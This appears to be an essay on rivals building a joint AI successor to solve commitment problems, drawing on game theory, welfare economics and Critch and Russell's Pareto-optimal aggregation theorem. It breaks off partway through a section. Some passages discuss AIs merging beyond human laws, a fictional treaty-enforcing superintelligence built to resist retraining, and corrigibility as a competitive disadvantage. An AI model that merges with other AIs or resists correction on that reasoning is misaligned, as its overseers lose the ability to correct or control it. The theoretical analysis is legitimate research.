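# Jointly built AI agents and merged values as commitments to mutual restraint

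## Why rivals struggle to promise restraint, and what a jointly built agent offers

A joint successor is an AI agent that rivals design together and then hand power to. The rivals might be states, companies or AI systems that already act independently. Writers on AI and conflict have proposed joint successors as a remedy when two powers would both gain from holding back but neither can rely on the other's promise to do so. Nobody has built such an agent. The available material comes mostly from game theory, political scientists' work on war, and a fairly small set of essays, forum posts and mailing-list messages.

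### Two powers that would both prefer a pause

Suppose two powers, A and B, each have AI systems so capable that an all-out push might give one of them lasting control over the other. Each can hold back or race. The table gives invented scores for each combination of choices, with A's score first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

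The scores come from each side's utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes to represent an agent's preferences, including those between gambles. For example, A scores a mutual pause at 3, so A prefers it to a coin toss between ruling (4) and submitting (0), which averages 2.

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A does better by racing either way. B reasons the same way, so both race, and each gets 1 when each could have had 3. A policy is Pareto-optimal when no change would make one party better off without making another worse off. Racing is not Pareto-optimal here, because both would be better off if both held back.

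This is the prisoners' dilemma. Players who meet repeatedly can often escape it, because whoever cheats can expect to be punished later. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) describes a case where this threat doesn't work. Two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but each would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Passing each other in the street every day for years doesn't help, because the one who trusts wrongly is dead and cannot retaliate.

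An AI race resembles the gunslingers' problem to the extent that it involves irreversible moves, which are actions that permanently close off options for others, such as seizing decisive power or claiming the resources of space. Most discussion of such moves stems from a fear of lock-in, a state in which some values or institutions can no longer change, for a very long time or forever. Other countries can respond to a broken trade agreement with tariffs the next year, but a country that breaks a pause in AI development and wins the race may leave nobody able to respond.

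A lot depends on the 4 in the table, though. If each government thought it would probably lose control of its own AI systems by racing alone, the 4 might drop below 3, and each would then hold back as long as it expected the other to. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and Fearon doubts that two states would have much trouble with it, because they would only need to talk. So some of the disagreement over whether a pause needs special mechanisms is about how much governments value winning alone.

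The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Two months later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must stay in control of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Statements like these could do much to bring about mutual restraint if the two countries are in a stag hunt, but if they face the payoffs in the table above, a statement with no penalty behind it would not change those payoffs.

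### Why rational rivals fail to settle

Fearon asked why rational states ever fight. War is costly, so there should always be some bargain that both sides prefer to it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple example. If one state has an 80% chance of winning, the weaker state could hand over 80% of the expected spoils, and both would avoid the cost of the war.

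Let the disputed stake be worth 1, let $p$ be A's chance of winning a war, and let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the two sides' costs of fighting. On average, war gives A $p - c_A$ and B $1 - p - c_B$. These amounts are the disagreement point, or what each party expects to get without a deal. Any settlement that gives A a share between $p - c_A$ and $p + c_B$ leaves both sides better off than war. With even odds and costs of 0.1 each, that range is 40% to 60%.

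Yet states do miss such bargains, and Fearon concludes that essentially two mechanisms can explain this without assuming irrationality. The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reason to misrepresent them. The second is a commitment problem, in which both sides can see a deal they prefer, but at least one would have an incentive to break it. Fearon also allows that some stakes may be impossible to divide, but finds this explanation less convincing because states can usually add side payments or take turns. Powell (2006) later argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems too, and that explanations based on information account poorly for long wars.

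Fearon illustrates private information with the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. These estimates added up to well over 100 percent, so no division of Korea and Manchuria could satisfy both sides. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but it had no good way to convey this. The Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

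Rivals can hide much of their AI work from each other. As the LessWrong post points out, satellites can reveal the size of a data centre but not the algorithms that run inside it, and outsiders see even less as developers keep their best models internal. Spies can uncover some of what is hidden.

The commitment problem can arise even when both sides know everything. In the earlier example of an even contest with costs of 0.1 each, imagine that whoever strikes first now wins 70% of the time. A would accept peace only if it got at least what a surprise attack would bring, which is 0.7 minus 0.1, or 0.6. B would also need at least 0.6, but there is only 1 to share. In Fearon's notation, if A wins with probability $p_f$ when it strikes first and $p_s$ when it strikes second, no peaceful division can enforce itself once $p_f - p_s$ is larger than $c_A + c_B$. Many divisions would still be better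 for both sides than the war they get, but the two sides can't count on each other to keep to one.

Fearon is cautious about how often this extreme case occurs. European leaders in July 1914 seem to have exaggerated the advantage of attacking first, but even they did not reason that one side would always attack whatever the terms, since they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more plausible that the advantage of going first narrows the range of workable bargains and so makes other causes of war worse. This is only partly reassuring for AI, because the technology is changing from month to month and the rivals have no long record of living peacefully with what comes next.

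A second version of the commitment problem, preventive war, fits the AI case better. It arises when power shifts over time. A rising state can offer generous terms today, but it cannot guarantee that it will honour them once it is stronger, and a declining state that foresees this may prefer to fight while it still can. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the argument to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. A country that develops it alone might gain a decisive advantage, and then no outside body could hold it to its earlier promises. The post puts the chance of such an advantage above 50%. That figure is a personal guess, but the argument requires only that rivals take the possibility seriously enough to consider attacking first.

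A joint successor is meant to solve the commitment problem. If A and B have both handed their power to a third agent, neither has the means to go back on the deal. It helps much less with private information, because the rivals still have to agree on terms before they build it, and those terms will depend on who each side thinks would win a conflict. They could write conditional terms into the agent, such as a larger share for a side that later proves a hidden strength, but asking for such a clause would reveal that a side is hiding something.

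### Devices that leave both powers in place

A joint successor is a commitment device, an arrangement that makes breaking a promise impossible or not worthwhile. Most commitment devices are far less drastic. In July 2026 a team led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes a verified deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) explains that the two countries would move almost all their AI chips into licensed data centres, where the other side's auditors could check that monitoring equipment was in place and working. The plan also includes kill switches held by the rival, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

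The inspections and switches are there to lower the 4 in the payoff table, because a country that cheats gets caught early and loses its data centres before it can win. Both countries remain separate powers, however, and either can still decide to throw the auditors out. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (Friedman, 2026) objects that the plan confuses a shared interest with a bargain that each side has reason to keep. It cites the plan's own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Those odds may be acceptable for a delay, but they look worse if a single breach could produce lock-in. In that case, an arrangement that removes the separate powers altogether starts to look attractive.

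### Trade or merge

The idea of removing them came from a comparison with companies. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson and the cryptographer Wei Dai discussed on a mailing list whether Intel and Microsoft should merge. Dai suggested that the two firms might already have gained some of the benefits of a merger by agreeing to lower their prices. Hanson (1999), in *Re: Merge Intel & Microsoft*, replied that such an agreement would be hard to monitor, since Intel could offer the computer maker Dell hidden discounts, and that it would face the same pressures that break up cartels.

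Nine years later, *trade or merge?* (Dai 2008) generalised the point. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. Trade brings transaction costs, because the companies have to bargain and enforce their contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these costs but increases agency costs, the losses that arise when the people who run an organisation pursue their own interests instead of its owners'. A merged company has more managers and employees to keep in line for as long as it exists.

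Dai argued that the balance changes for AIs. Trade between them would still involve the same transaction costs, but two AIs could merge by building a third that pursues a weighted average of their utility functions, then transferring all their information and physical assets to it. The new AI would have no private interests, so there would be no perpetual agency costs. The original AIs would need to verify its goals only once, during construction, which Dai expected to be much easier than checking an AI that is already running. Dai also suggested that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

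The argument assumes that an AI optimises a score, a picture of intelligence that Dai had previously disputed. The brief reply in the 2008 post is that an AI might have some goals that don't fit this picture, such as finding answers to philosophical questions, but once it has satisfied those, one could describe its work on the rest as optimisation. That seems reasonable for an idealised AI. It is less clear that it applies to a government, whose aims are vague, contested at home and liable to change at the next election.

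Alexander (2018) named the idea the "values handshake" in *The Hour I First Believed*, a deliberately wild speculation about God published on April Fools' Day. He imagines that humans build an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, while aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy build one whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks. A war between them would waste resources, might leave the winner vulnerable to someone else, and could drive the loser to destroy everything. If the paperclip AI had a 60% chance of winning, both could instead replace themselves with a child superintelligence that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. The 60 and the 40 are weights that set how much each party's utility counts in the new agent's objective.

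Alexander gives two reasons for superintelligences to merge rather than divide the universe. Some resources may be better for paperclips and others for thumbtacks, and a single agent can put each to its best use without haggling. A single agent would also present a united front to a third party. Both are real advantages over a partition, but Alexander assumes that the superintelligences trust each other and that they know and agree on the odds of victory. Those assumptions remove both of Fearon's obstacles. The handshake explains why rivals might want to merge, but Dai's jointly constructed third AI is the better starting point for explaining how they could do it without trust.

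Dai returned to the subject in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), a post about the cost of coordination inside companies. With human employees, that cost grows faster than the company does and eventually limits its size. AI that matches the full range of human abilities could remove much of that limit.

In the post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai (2019) drew two conclusions about AI safety. The first was a reply to Hanson, who had hoped that humans could live comfortably among far more capable machines, much like retirees in a foreign country, as long as the machines kept the peace among themselves using the same laws that protected human property. Dai argued that this hope would probably fail because AIs able to merge would not need laws among themselves. The second was that corrigible AI, which lets its overseers correct it,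 retrain it or shut it down, might be at a disadvantage because it seemingly could not merge with an AI that isn't corrigible or that answers to different overseers. Dai offered both points tentatively and asked readers whether they agreed with the premise.

### Three designs

Dai's third AI is a merged agent, a joint successor that pursues a combination of the parties' goals. Dai's post mentions in passing that the new AI would also blend the parties' priors, the probabilities that each party assigns before the successor starts to observe the world.

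A treaty-bound agent has the narrower job of enforcing agreed terms, rather than pursuing the parties' goals in general. The best-known example is fictional. In the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., April 2025), an American and a Chinese superintelligence design a new AI called Consensus-1, whose primary imperative is to enforce a treaty between them. The imperative takes precedence over any later orders or attempts at retraining. Consensus-1 is deliberately not corrigible on this point, because an agent that either side could retrain would be no safer than an ordinary promise. An appendix distinguishes an AI that carries out a compromise between the parties' interests from one that must always obey their treaty. According to the appendix, the design work is impossible today but would become easy once developers know how to make a superintelligence follow a written specification, since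 a treaty could serve as the specification.

A merged agent's utility function scores every outcome, so the agent will keep to a pause only as long as the combined goals favour one. If both parties want to expand into space, it may well start at once. A treaty-bound agent can enforce a pause even on days when neither party would choose to continue it, but it has no instructions where the treaty has no clause. The treaty-bound design also looks like a more natural fit for states, which can write treaties but have nothing resembling a precise utility function.

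The remaining design, mutual self-modification, creates no new agent. Each party rewrites itself to pursue the same combined goals but keeps its own hardware and resources. Dai thought this would work just as well as a merger for minds that cannot merge but can alter themselves, as long as someone can verify and enforce the agreement, "say with the help of a trusted third party".

The payoff table shows why the two sides need a third party. Suppose A rewrites itself and B only pretends to. A now works partly for B, while B still works entirely for itself, and A again gets the 0. So each side would like the other to go first. While there are many blocs, an outsider can inspect both sides and punish a cheat. But each successful agreement leaves fewer outsiders, and Dai noticed that the process might stop at two blocs, because no third party would remain.

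Two dominant AI powers would be in roughly that position from the start. An enforcer of any agreement between them would have to be stronger than either, which would make it a guardian, a single agent or body strong enough to protect everyone and therefore to dominate everyone. No such body exists, so the two would have to create one. A joint successor is a proposed way to do that. Its advantage is that both sides can watch it being built, and neither has to rewrite itself first while relying on the other's word.

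## Combining two sets of goals into one

Two powers need a rule for combining their utility functions into one before they can build a merged agent. Dai proposed a weighted average in 2008. The main argument for that formula is much older and comes from welfare economics, where the problem was how a society should rank policies when its members want different things.

### Why a weighted sum

An expected-utility maximiser multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued that if every member of a group chooses this way, and the group as a whole does too, then one further condition forces the group's utility function to be a weighted sum of the members' own. For two parties:

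$$U = w_1U_1 + w_2U_2$$

The further condition is a Pareto principle. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it for lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each. If every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, the group must too, and if at least one of them strictly prefers it, the group must strictly prefer it too. Everyone has to accept the same probabilities, and Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that the theorem does not extend to parties who rely on their own beliefs.

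Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use an example with fruit to prove that these assumptions lead to a sum. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each has a scale that runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. Ann scores an apple at $a$, and Bob scores a strawberry at $s$. The group's scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. Let $w$ be the group's score when Ann gets a banana and Bob gets a coconut, and let $v$ be its score for the reverse.

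Suppose Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a coconut. Ann would be just as happy with a gamble that gives her a banana with probability $a$ and a coconut otherwise, and Bob gets a coconut either way. By the Pareto principle the group is indifferent too, so an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob is worth $aw$ to the group. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob is worth $sv$.

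Suppose Ann and Bob could face either of two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each has an even chance of getting their fruit in either toss, so both are indifferent between the tosses, and the group must be too. If $x$ is the group's value for the apple and the strawberry together, the first toss is worth half of $x$ and the second is worth half of $aw + sv$, so $x = aw + sv$.

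The argument depends mainly on the group's indifference between the two tosses. In the first toss Ann and Bob win or lose together, while in the second exactly one of them wins. Anyone who thinks a group should care about that difference has to reject one of the premises.

The weights $w$ and $v$ also depend on how each person's scale is set up. Suppose Ann's scale ran up to grapes, and she was indifferent between a banana and an even chance of grapes or a coconut. Every score on her scale would halve, so her weight would have to double to keep the group's ranking the same. Both scales represent her preferences equally well, so "equal weights" has no meaning until the parties agree on how to measure utility. Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, imagines a Cookie Monster who gets a bazillion units of utility from every cookie. Adding those units to everyone else's would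 direct almost all resources to cookies. Rivals planning a merger would anticipate this and negotiate scales and weights together, and the result would depend on their bargaining power.

Much of the philosophical literature asks whether the theorem supports utilitarianism, because scores inferred from choices between gambles may not measure how well anyone's life is going. Greaves thinks this dispute is largely a matter of words. Two AIs planning a merger can ignore it, since each only needs to know how well the successor will serve its own preferences.

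### Paperclips and staples

Harsanyi's theorem describes what a group agent must look like if there is one, but not whether the parties would agree to create it. Soon after proposing mergers, Dai found a case where they wouldn't. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) imagines one AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another that wants to turn it into staples. Each gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its item, and 0 otherwise. At most one of them can succeed, and both would fail if, for example, they fought a ruinous war or split the universe evenly.

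Dai does not specify the probabilities, so suppose that a merged agent would have a 0.98 chance of reaching the paperclip target if it tried, and a 0.96 chance of reaching the staple target. In a war, each AI would have a 0.30 chance of reaching its own target.

| Arrangement | Paperclip AI's chance | Staple AI's chance |
|---|---|---|
| War | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Half the universe each | 0 | 0 |
| Merged agent with equal weights | 0.98 | 0 |
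| Fair coin toss between the two goals | 0.49 | 0.48 |

With equal weights, the merged agent compares 0.98 with 0.96 and makes only paperclips. The staple AI can predict this and would rather fight. Shifting the weights doesn't help, because any shift large enough to change the agent's choice makes it stop making paperclips altogether, and then the paperclip AI refuses. A fair coin toss gives both AIs much better odds than war, so both accept it.

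Dai thought the weaker party should agree only if the merger gave it close to a 50% chance of success. That condition is stricter than necessary when war is this destructive. The paperclip AI gains if the toss favours paperclips with a probability above about 0.31, and the staple AI gains if that probability is below about 0.69.

A weighted sum allows the coin toss only when the two goals tie, which happens when $0.98\,w_1 = 0.96\,w_2$. If the weights add up to 1, they are about 0.495 for paperclips and 0.505 for staples. The agent then scores either goal at about 0.485, and any lottery between them gets the same score. A fair toss, a toss loaded 90 to 10, and making paperclips for certain are therefore all optimal. A contract that specified only the weights would allow all of these, so the parties also have to specify a tie-break, which in this case determines what each of them gets.

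The tie is also fragile. If the agent later learned that its chance of success with staples was 0.95 instead of 0.96, paperclips would win outright and the tie-break would never apply.

### Drawing the weights by lot

A proposal on LessWrong avoids this problem. The parties bargain over a probability distribution of weights, draw one set of weights from it, and build an agent that maximises the resulting weighted sum. For example, the paperclip and staple AIs could agree to a 50% chance of weighting paperclips at 0.6 and staples at 0.4, and a 50% chance of the reverse. If they draw the first pair, the new agent scores paperclips at 0.588 and staples at 0.384, so it makes paperclips. If they draw the second, it scores them at 0.392 and 0.576, so it makes staples. The scores aren't close in either case, so a small change in the odds of success won't change what the agent makes.

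The two parties should draw the weights only once. An agent that drew new weights every day would spend about half its time on each goal and could fill half the universe with paperclips and half with staples, an outcome worth nothing to either party.

Many mergers would not need a lottery. On a graph with one party's utility on each axis, the results of the Pareto-optimal policies in the paperclip case form a straight line from 0.98 on one axis to 0.96 on the other. Maximizing a weighted sum of the two utilities then leads either to one end of the line or to a tie along its whole length. If the results instead form a curve that bulges outwards, each pair of weights can lead to a single compromise. The forum post *Total utilitarianism is fine* points out that real people usually have diminishing returns, which produce this bulge.

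Suppose each AI's utility is the square root of its share of the universe, so that the first few galaxies matter more than the last few. Equal weights give each AI half, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give them about 69% and 31%. No coin toss is needed, and a small change in the weights shifts only a small share of the universe from one AI to the other.

In Alexander's values handshake, weights of 60 for paperclips and 40 for thumbtacks don't generally produce a 60–40 mix. If every extra paperclip or thumbtack is worth the same as the last one, and both cost the same to make, an agent with those weights makes only paperclips. The result is different if half the planets can each yield either two paperclips or one thumbtack, and the other half either one paperclip or two thumbtacks. Any paperclip weight between one third and two thirds then leads the agent to use each planet for whichever product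 it yields more of, so a weight of 0.6 gains the paperclip AI nothing over 0.5.

How often rivals would need a lottery therefore depends on what they want. Governments that want territory, wealth and security probably get diminishing returns from most of these, so a fixed weighted sum of their goals could give each of them something. Rivals that want sole control of the future are closer to the paperclip case, because half of that control may be worth very little to them.

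### Whether the merged agent is rational

Dai drew a broader conclusion from the example: two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational AI but agree to merge into an irrational one. Standard decision theory includes an independence axiom, which requires an agent that prefers one prospect to another to keep that preference when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. A coin toss between two plans can therefore never be better than both of them, so an agent that insists on the toss violates the axiom. Dai suspected that the standard theory fits individuals, and that AIs representing groups might need a wider idea of rationality.

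The lottery over weights suggests a solution. The contributor cousin it argued on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, that two merging AIs would want to reach the Pareto frontier, the set of Pareto-optimal results. On this view, a merger reaches the frontier if and only if it produces an expected-utility maximiser. Where the frontier is flat, the parties toss a coin to decide which maximiser to build. The toss is part of their agreement, so the finished agent never has to prefer a gamble to a certainty.

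The lottery answers Dai's puzzle in theory, but both AIs would have to give up their resources before the draw. If the staple AI still had its own resources when the coin landed on paperclips, its chances would fall from 0.48 to zero, and a war that offered 0.30 would become attractive again. Whatever held the resources in the meantime would have to carry out the result. A simple mechanism with no other goals could do this, but a more capable agent would need some reason to honour the lottery, which again raises the question of what kind of preferences it should have.

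Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, describe a similar case, which Peter Diamond raised as an objection to Harsanyi in 1967. A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens. If the government is indifferent about who gets the good, the independence axiom requires it to be indifferent between giving the good to the first citizen and tossing a coin. Many people think the coin toss is fairer. Harsanyi replied by asking why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than the lottery of birth and personal history that has already taken place. That reply has less force in a merger, because the staple AI can reject any deal that gives it less than war would, even if it doesn't care about fairness.

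### Multiplying instead of adding

Garrabrant's geometric rationality responds to such cases by changing the formula. The merged agent averages each party's utility over the possible results of a lottery, then multiplies the two averages and looks for the largest product. If $q$ is the probability of choosing paperclips, it maximises

$$0.98q \times 0.96(1-q)$$

Choosing either goal for certain gives a product of zero. The best value of $q$ is one half, so this agent strictly prefers the fair toss and doesn't need a tie-break clause.

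A product also removes the problem of scale. Multiplying all of Ann's scores by a thousand makes every product a thousand times larger, so their order stays the same. But the parties still need to agree on what counts as zero, because adding a constant to someone's scores can change which product is largest. Another forum post, *unpacking geometric rationality*, measures each party's gain from the best it could do without cooperating. With war as the zero point in the paperclip case, the best $q$ is about 0.497. The choice of zero point barely matters here because the two AIs are equally good at war, but it would matter a lot between unequal rivals.

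Parties can also have unequal weights, which appear as exponents. If two AIs each value every galaxy equally and the first gets a share $x$, maximising $x^{0.6}(1-x)^{0.4}$ gives the first AI 60% of the galaxies, which is the mix Alexander described.

Garrabrant shows that in a single choice, one can always rescale the utilities so that the geometric agent's pick, the option with the largest product, also has the largest sum. In the paperclip example, this rescaling gives the tie weights again, about 0.495 and 0.505. At those weights, the fair toss ties for the largest sum but is the only option with the largest product.

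The differences show up over a series of choices. Garrabrant gives the example of a married couple choosing a city, which the post on unpacking the theory retells. When the only options are Boston, which the husband prefers, and Atlanta, which the wife prefers, they choose Boston. They then learn that they might move to San Francisco, which the husband would like even more. In fairness to the wife, they agree to settle in Atlanta if San Francisco falls through. The chance of a third city has reversed their choice between the first two, which violates independence. If San Francisco does fall through, a trader might offer, for a fee, to switch them back to Boston. They refuse because the husband has already had his chance at something better. Their refusal makes sense only if they remember the chance they agreed to take.

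An agent without that memory can leave both parties worse off. Epstein and Segal give an example with one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to either of two people, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to either person, and two units are worth 3. The plan with the largest product is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, for an expected 7 each. Suppose the first person wins the toss. Following the plan gives the winner 12 and the loser 2, with a product of 24, while giving the loser all the money gives them 10 and 3, with a product of 30. An agent that applied the formula again after the toss would therefore break the plan. If both people knew this in advance, each would expect only 6.5 instead of 7.

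An equal-weight sum has no such problem, since following the plan gives a total of 14 and breaking it gives 13. Epstein and Segal would keep the preference for lotteries but adjust the formula after each toss to account for the chances people had before it. They use the same idea to answer the objection that someone who values fairness would want to keep tossing the coin forever. Once someone has won a fair toss, the two people no longer have equal claims.

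Their own formula covers a range between adding and multiplying. For two parties, a symmetrical version is

$$\lambda(u_1^2+u_2^2)+2u_1u_2$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the parties' expected utilities, measured so that they are positive. When $\lambda$ is 0, this ranks options by their product. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the ranking approaches that of a plain sum. Rivals could therefore bargain over how much the merged agent should favour compromise, although every value below 1 requires it to keep track of past lotteries.

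*Total utilitarianism is fine* objects to the whole project. It argues that if Alice and Bob want a fair split, a model that gives them no diminishing returns describes their utilities wrongly. Maximizing a product is also equivalent to maximizing a sum of logarithms, so anyone who prefers products could add the logarithms of the utilities instead.

The first point works for money and territory, but it doesn't help the staple AI, whose goal is all or nothing. The second works only when nothing is left to chance. Taking the logarithm of each outcome would make the coin toss infinitely bad, because one AI always ends up with zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The geometric agent instead averages over the toss before taking the logarithm, which makes the toss attractive and also breaks the independence axiom.

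Others would save the axiom by describing the outcomes in more detail. "Paperclips after a fair draw" and "paperclips without a draw" could count as different outcomes, and an ordinary expected-utility maximiser could prefer the first. *Fairness and risk attitudes* cautions that this approach still needs an exact method for redescribing outcomes, and that it might not capture the judgement about fairness without contradictions. The designers of a merged agent would have to define a fair draw precisely enough that the agent couldn't satisfy the definition with a rigged one.

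It is also unclear whether breaking the axiom would put a merged agent at a disadvantage. The forum post *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options* tentatively offers economies as a counterexample. (VNM stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern, who set out the standard axioms.) People who expect some event spend money preparing for it, which leaves them with less influence if it doesn't happen, so what an economy collectively pursues can depend on possibilities that never came about. Economies nevertheless become more capable over time. But a merged agent, unlike an economy, has to convince two suspicious rivals that it will keep a bargain. Fixed weights make this easier, because the rivals can check the agent's formula without also checking its record of every lottery it has run.

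## Combining goals when the parties disagree about the facts

Fixed weights are easy to check, but the case for them depends on both parties assigning the same probabilities to possible outcomes. Rivals in an AI race may disagree about how dangerous the technology is, how fast it will improve and who is ahead. Dai's 2008 message that introduced the paperclip and staple AIs also described two AIs that refuse to merge because they disagree about a fact.

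### The locked safe

The two AIs find an alien artefact that looks like a safe with a combination lock. According to a plaque, they can try to open it the next day for $1 per combination. Each AI values the contents at 3 units of utility and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure that its guess at the combination is right, but their guesses differ because they have different priors.

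If they stay separate, each AI expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its guess, which beats keeping the dollar. If they first merge into an agent that averages their priors, that agent gives each guess a probability of 0.45. A try is then worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, and the merged agent leaves the safe alone. Both AIs can predict this, so they refuse to merge. The result doesn't depend on Dai's exact figures. Even if each AI gave the other's guess all of its remaining 10%, the average would be 0.5 and a try would be worth only 1.5.

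Economists had already encountered a general form of this problem. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, cite proofs from 1979 and 1995 that no method can combine people's utilities and beliefs into one expected-utility maximiser while respecting every unanimous preference, unless one person dictates the result. The designers of a merged agent therefore have to let one party dictate, override some unanimous preferences, or build an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility.

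### The theorem

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, kept the respect for unanimous preferences and worked out what else had to change. In their setup, two parties plan to build an agent that will act for a fixed number of steps. At each step the agent observes something and then acts, and it remembers everything. Each party has its own model of the world's possible states, how actions change them, and how likely each state is to produce each observation. The models can differ, as long as they allow the same observations, actions and number of steps. Each party also has a utility function over the whole course of events.

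Before the agent starts, each party uses its own model to calculate how much utility it expects from a proposed policy, and these expectations determine which policies are Pareto-optimal. The theorem states that every Pareto-optimal policy has a pair of starting weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, such that at each step $i$ the agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$w_1\,P_1(o_{\le i}\mid a_{<i})\,E_1[U_1\mid h_i,a]\;+\;w_2\,P_2(o_{\le i}\mid a_{<i})\,E_2[U_2\mid h_i,a]$$

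Here $h_i$ is everything the agent has seen and done so far. $P_1(o_{\le i}\mid a_{<i})$ is the probability party 1's prior assigned to the agent's observations, given the agent's actions. $E_1[U_1\mid h_i,a]$ is the utility party 1 would now expect from action $a$. The converse also holds as long as both starting weights are above zero.

The proof first shows that the pairs of expectations the parties can reach form a convex shape, because the agent can toss a coin at the outset to choose between any two policies. Every Pareto-optimal point of such a shape maximises some weighted sum of the two expectations. This gives the starting weights, but not how the agent should respond to what it sees.

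Critch and Russell imagine a weighted coin that decides whose beliefs are true. With probability $w_1$, the world works as party 1 believes and the agent is scored by $U_1$. With probability $w_2$, party 2's beliefs and utility function apply instead. The agent never sees the coin. Its expected score in this game equals the weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, so the Pareto-optimal policies are the best ways to play. Because the game has only one player and one score, ordinary decision theory applies, and the agent should treat each observation as evidence of how the coin landed. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin chose party 1's world is proportional to $w_1$ times the probability that party 1 gave to the observations. This product is party 1's current weight in the formula.

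The agent judges each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, updated on what the agent has observed. It also shifts weight toward the party whose prior gave those observations a higher probability. If the parties share a prior, these probabilities are always equal and cancel out, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights.

Critch (2017) had already derived the same formula in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* and commented on how strange the coin is. The agent acts as if one party had the correct goals and evidence about the world could reveal which one. Neither party has to believe this. Each may keep its factual beliefs separate from its goals, and the two become linked only because each party wants a deal that favors it if its own predictions come true.

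An agent that followed the formula would open Dai's safe. With equal starting weights, it would value each AI's guess at 2.7 on that AI's behalf, try both combinations, and give the contents to whichever AI was right. Both AIs could accept that merger.

### Betting on a cake

Critch and Russell illustrate the theorem with a cake. Alice and Bob own a robot that will either cut the cake in half or give all of it to one of them. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

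If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. They have in effect bet on the colour, and both prefer this bet to sharing.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet. If its weight on Alice is $r$, it scores the three options at $30r$, 20 and $30(1-r)$, whatever the colour.

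| Weight on Alice | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Cuts it in half | 20 | 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake | 30 | 0 |
| Starts equal, then shifts | Lets the colour decide | 27 | 27 |

At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie, and the robot could use the colour to choose between them. But one of the two people would still expect at most 20.

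Shifting the weights solves the problem. If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, the robot multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, then scales the results to add up to 1, which gives new weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the cake now scores 27, cutting it in half scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3.

The difference between 20 and 27 could determine whether the parties share at all. If Alice expected 23 from buying her own robot and competing with Bob's, she would reject an even split but accept the bet. Critch and Russell have nations in mind as well as households. Two countries that can't agree on what a shared AI should do may each build their own, and the resulting race would give both less time to make their systems safe. Critch's main motive for the work was to make joint ownership more attractive than building separate systems and racing.

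### When both sides want a bad bet

Alice and Bob can't both be right about the cake. If the true chance of red is $q$, the bet gives Alice $30q$ on average and Bob $30(1-q)$. That adds up to 30, while an even split gives them a total of 40. The bet is at least as good as sharing for Alice only if $q$ is at least 2/3, and for Bob only if $q$ is at most 1/3, so it can't be at least as good for both.

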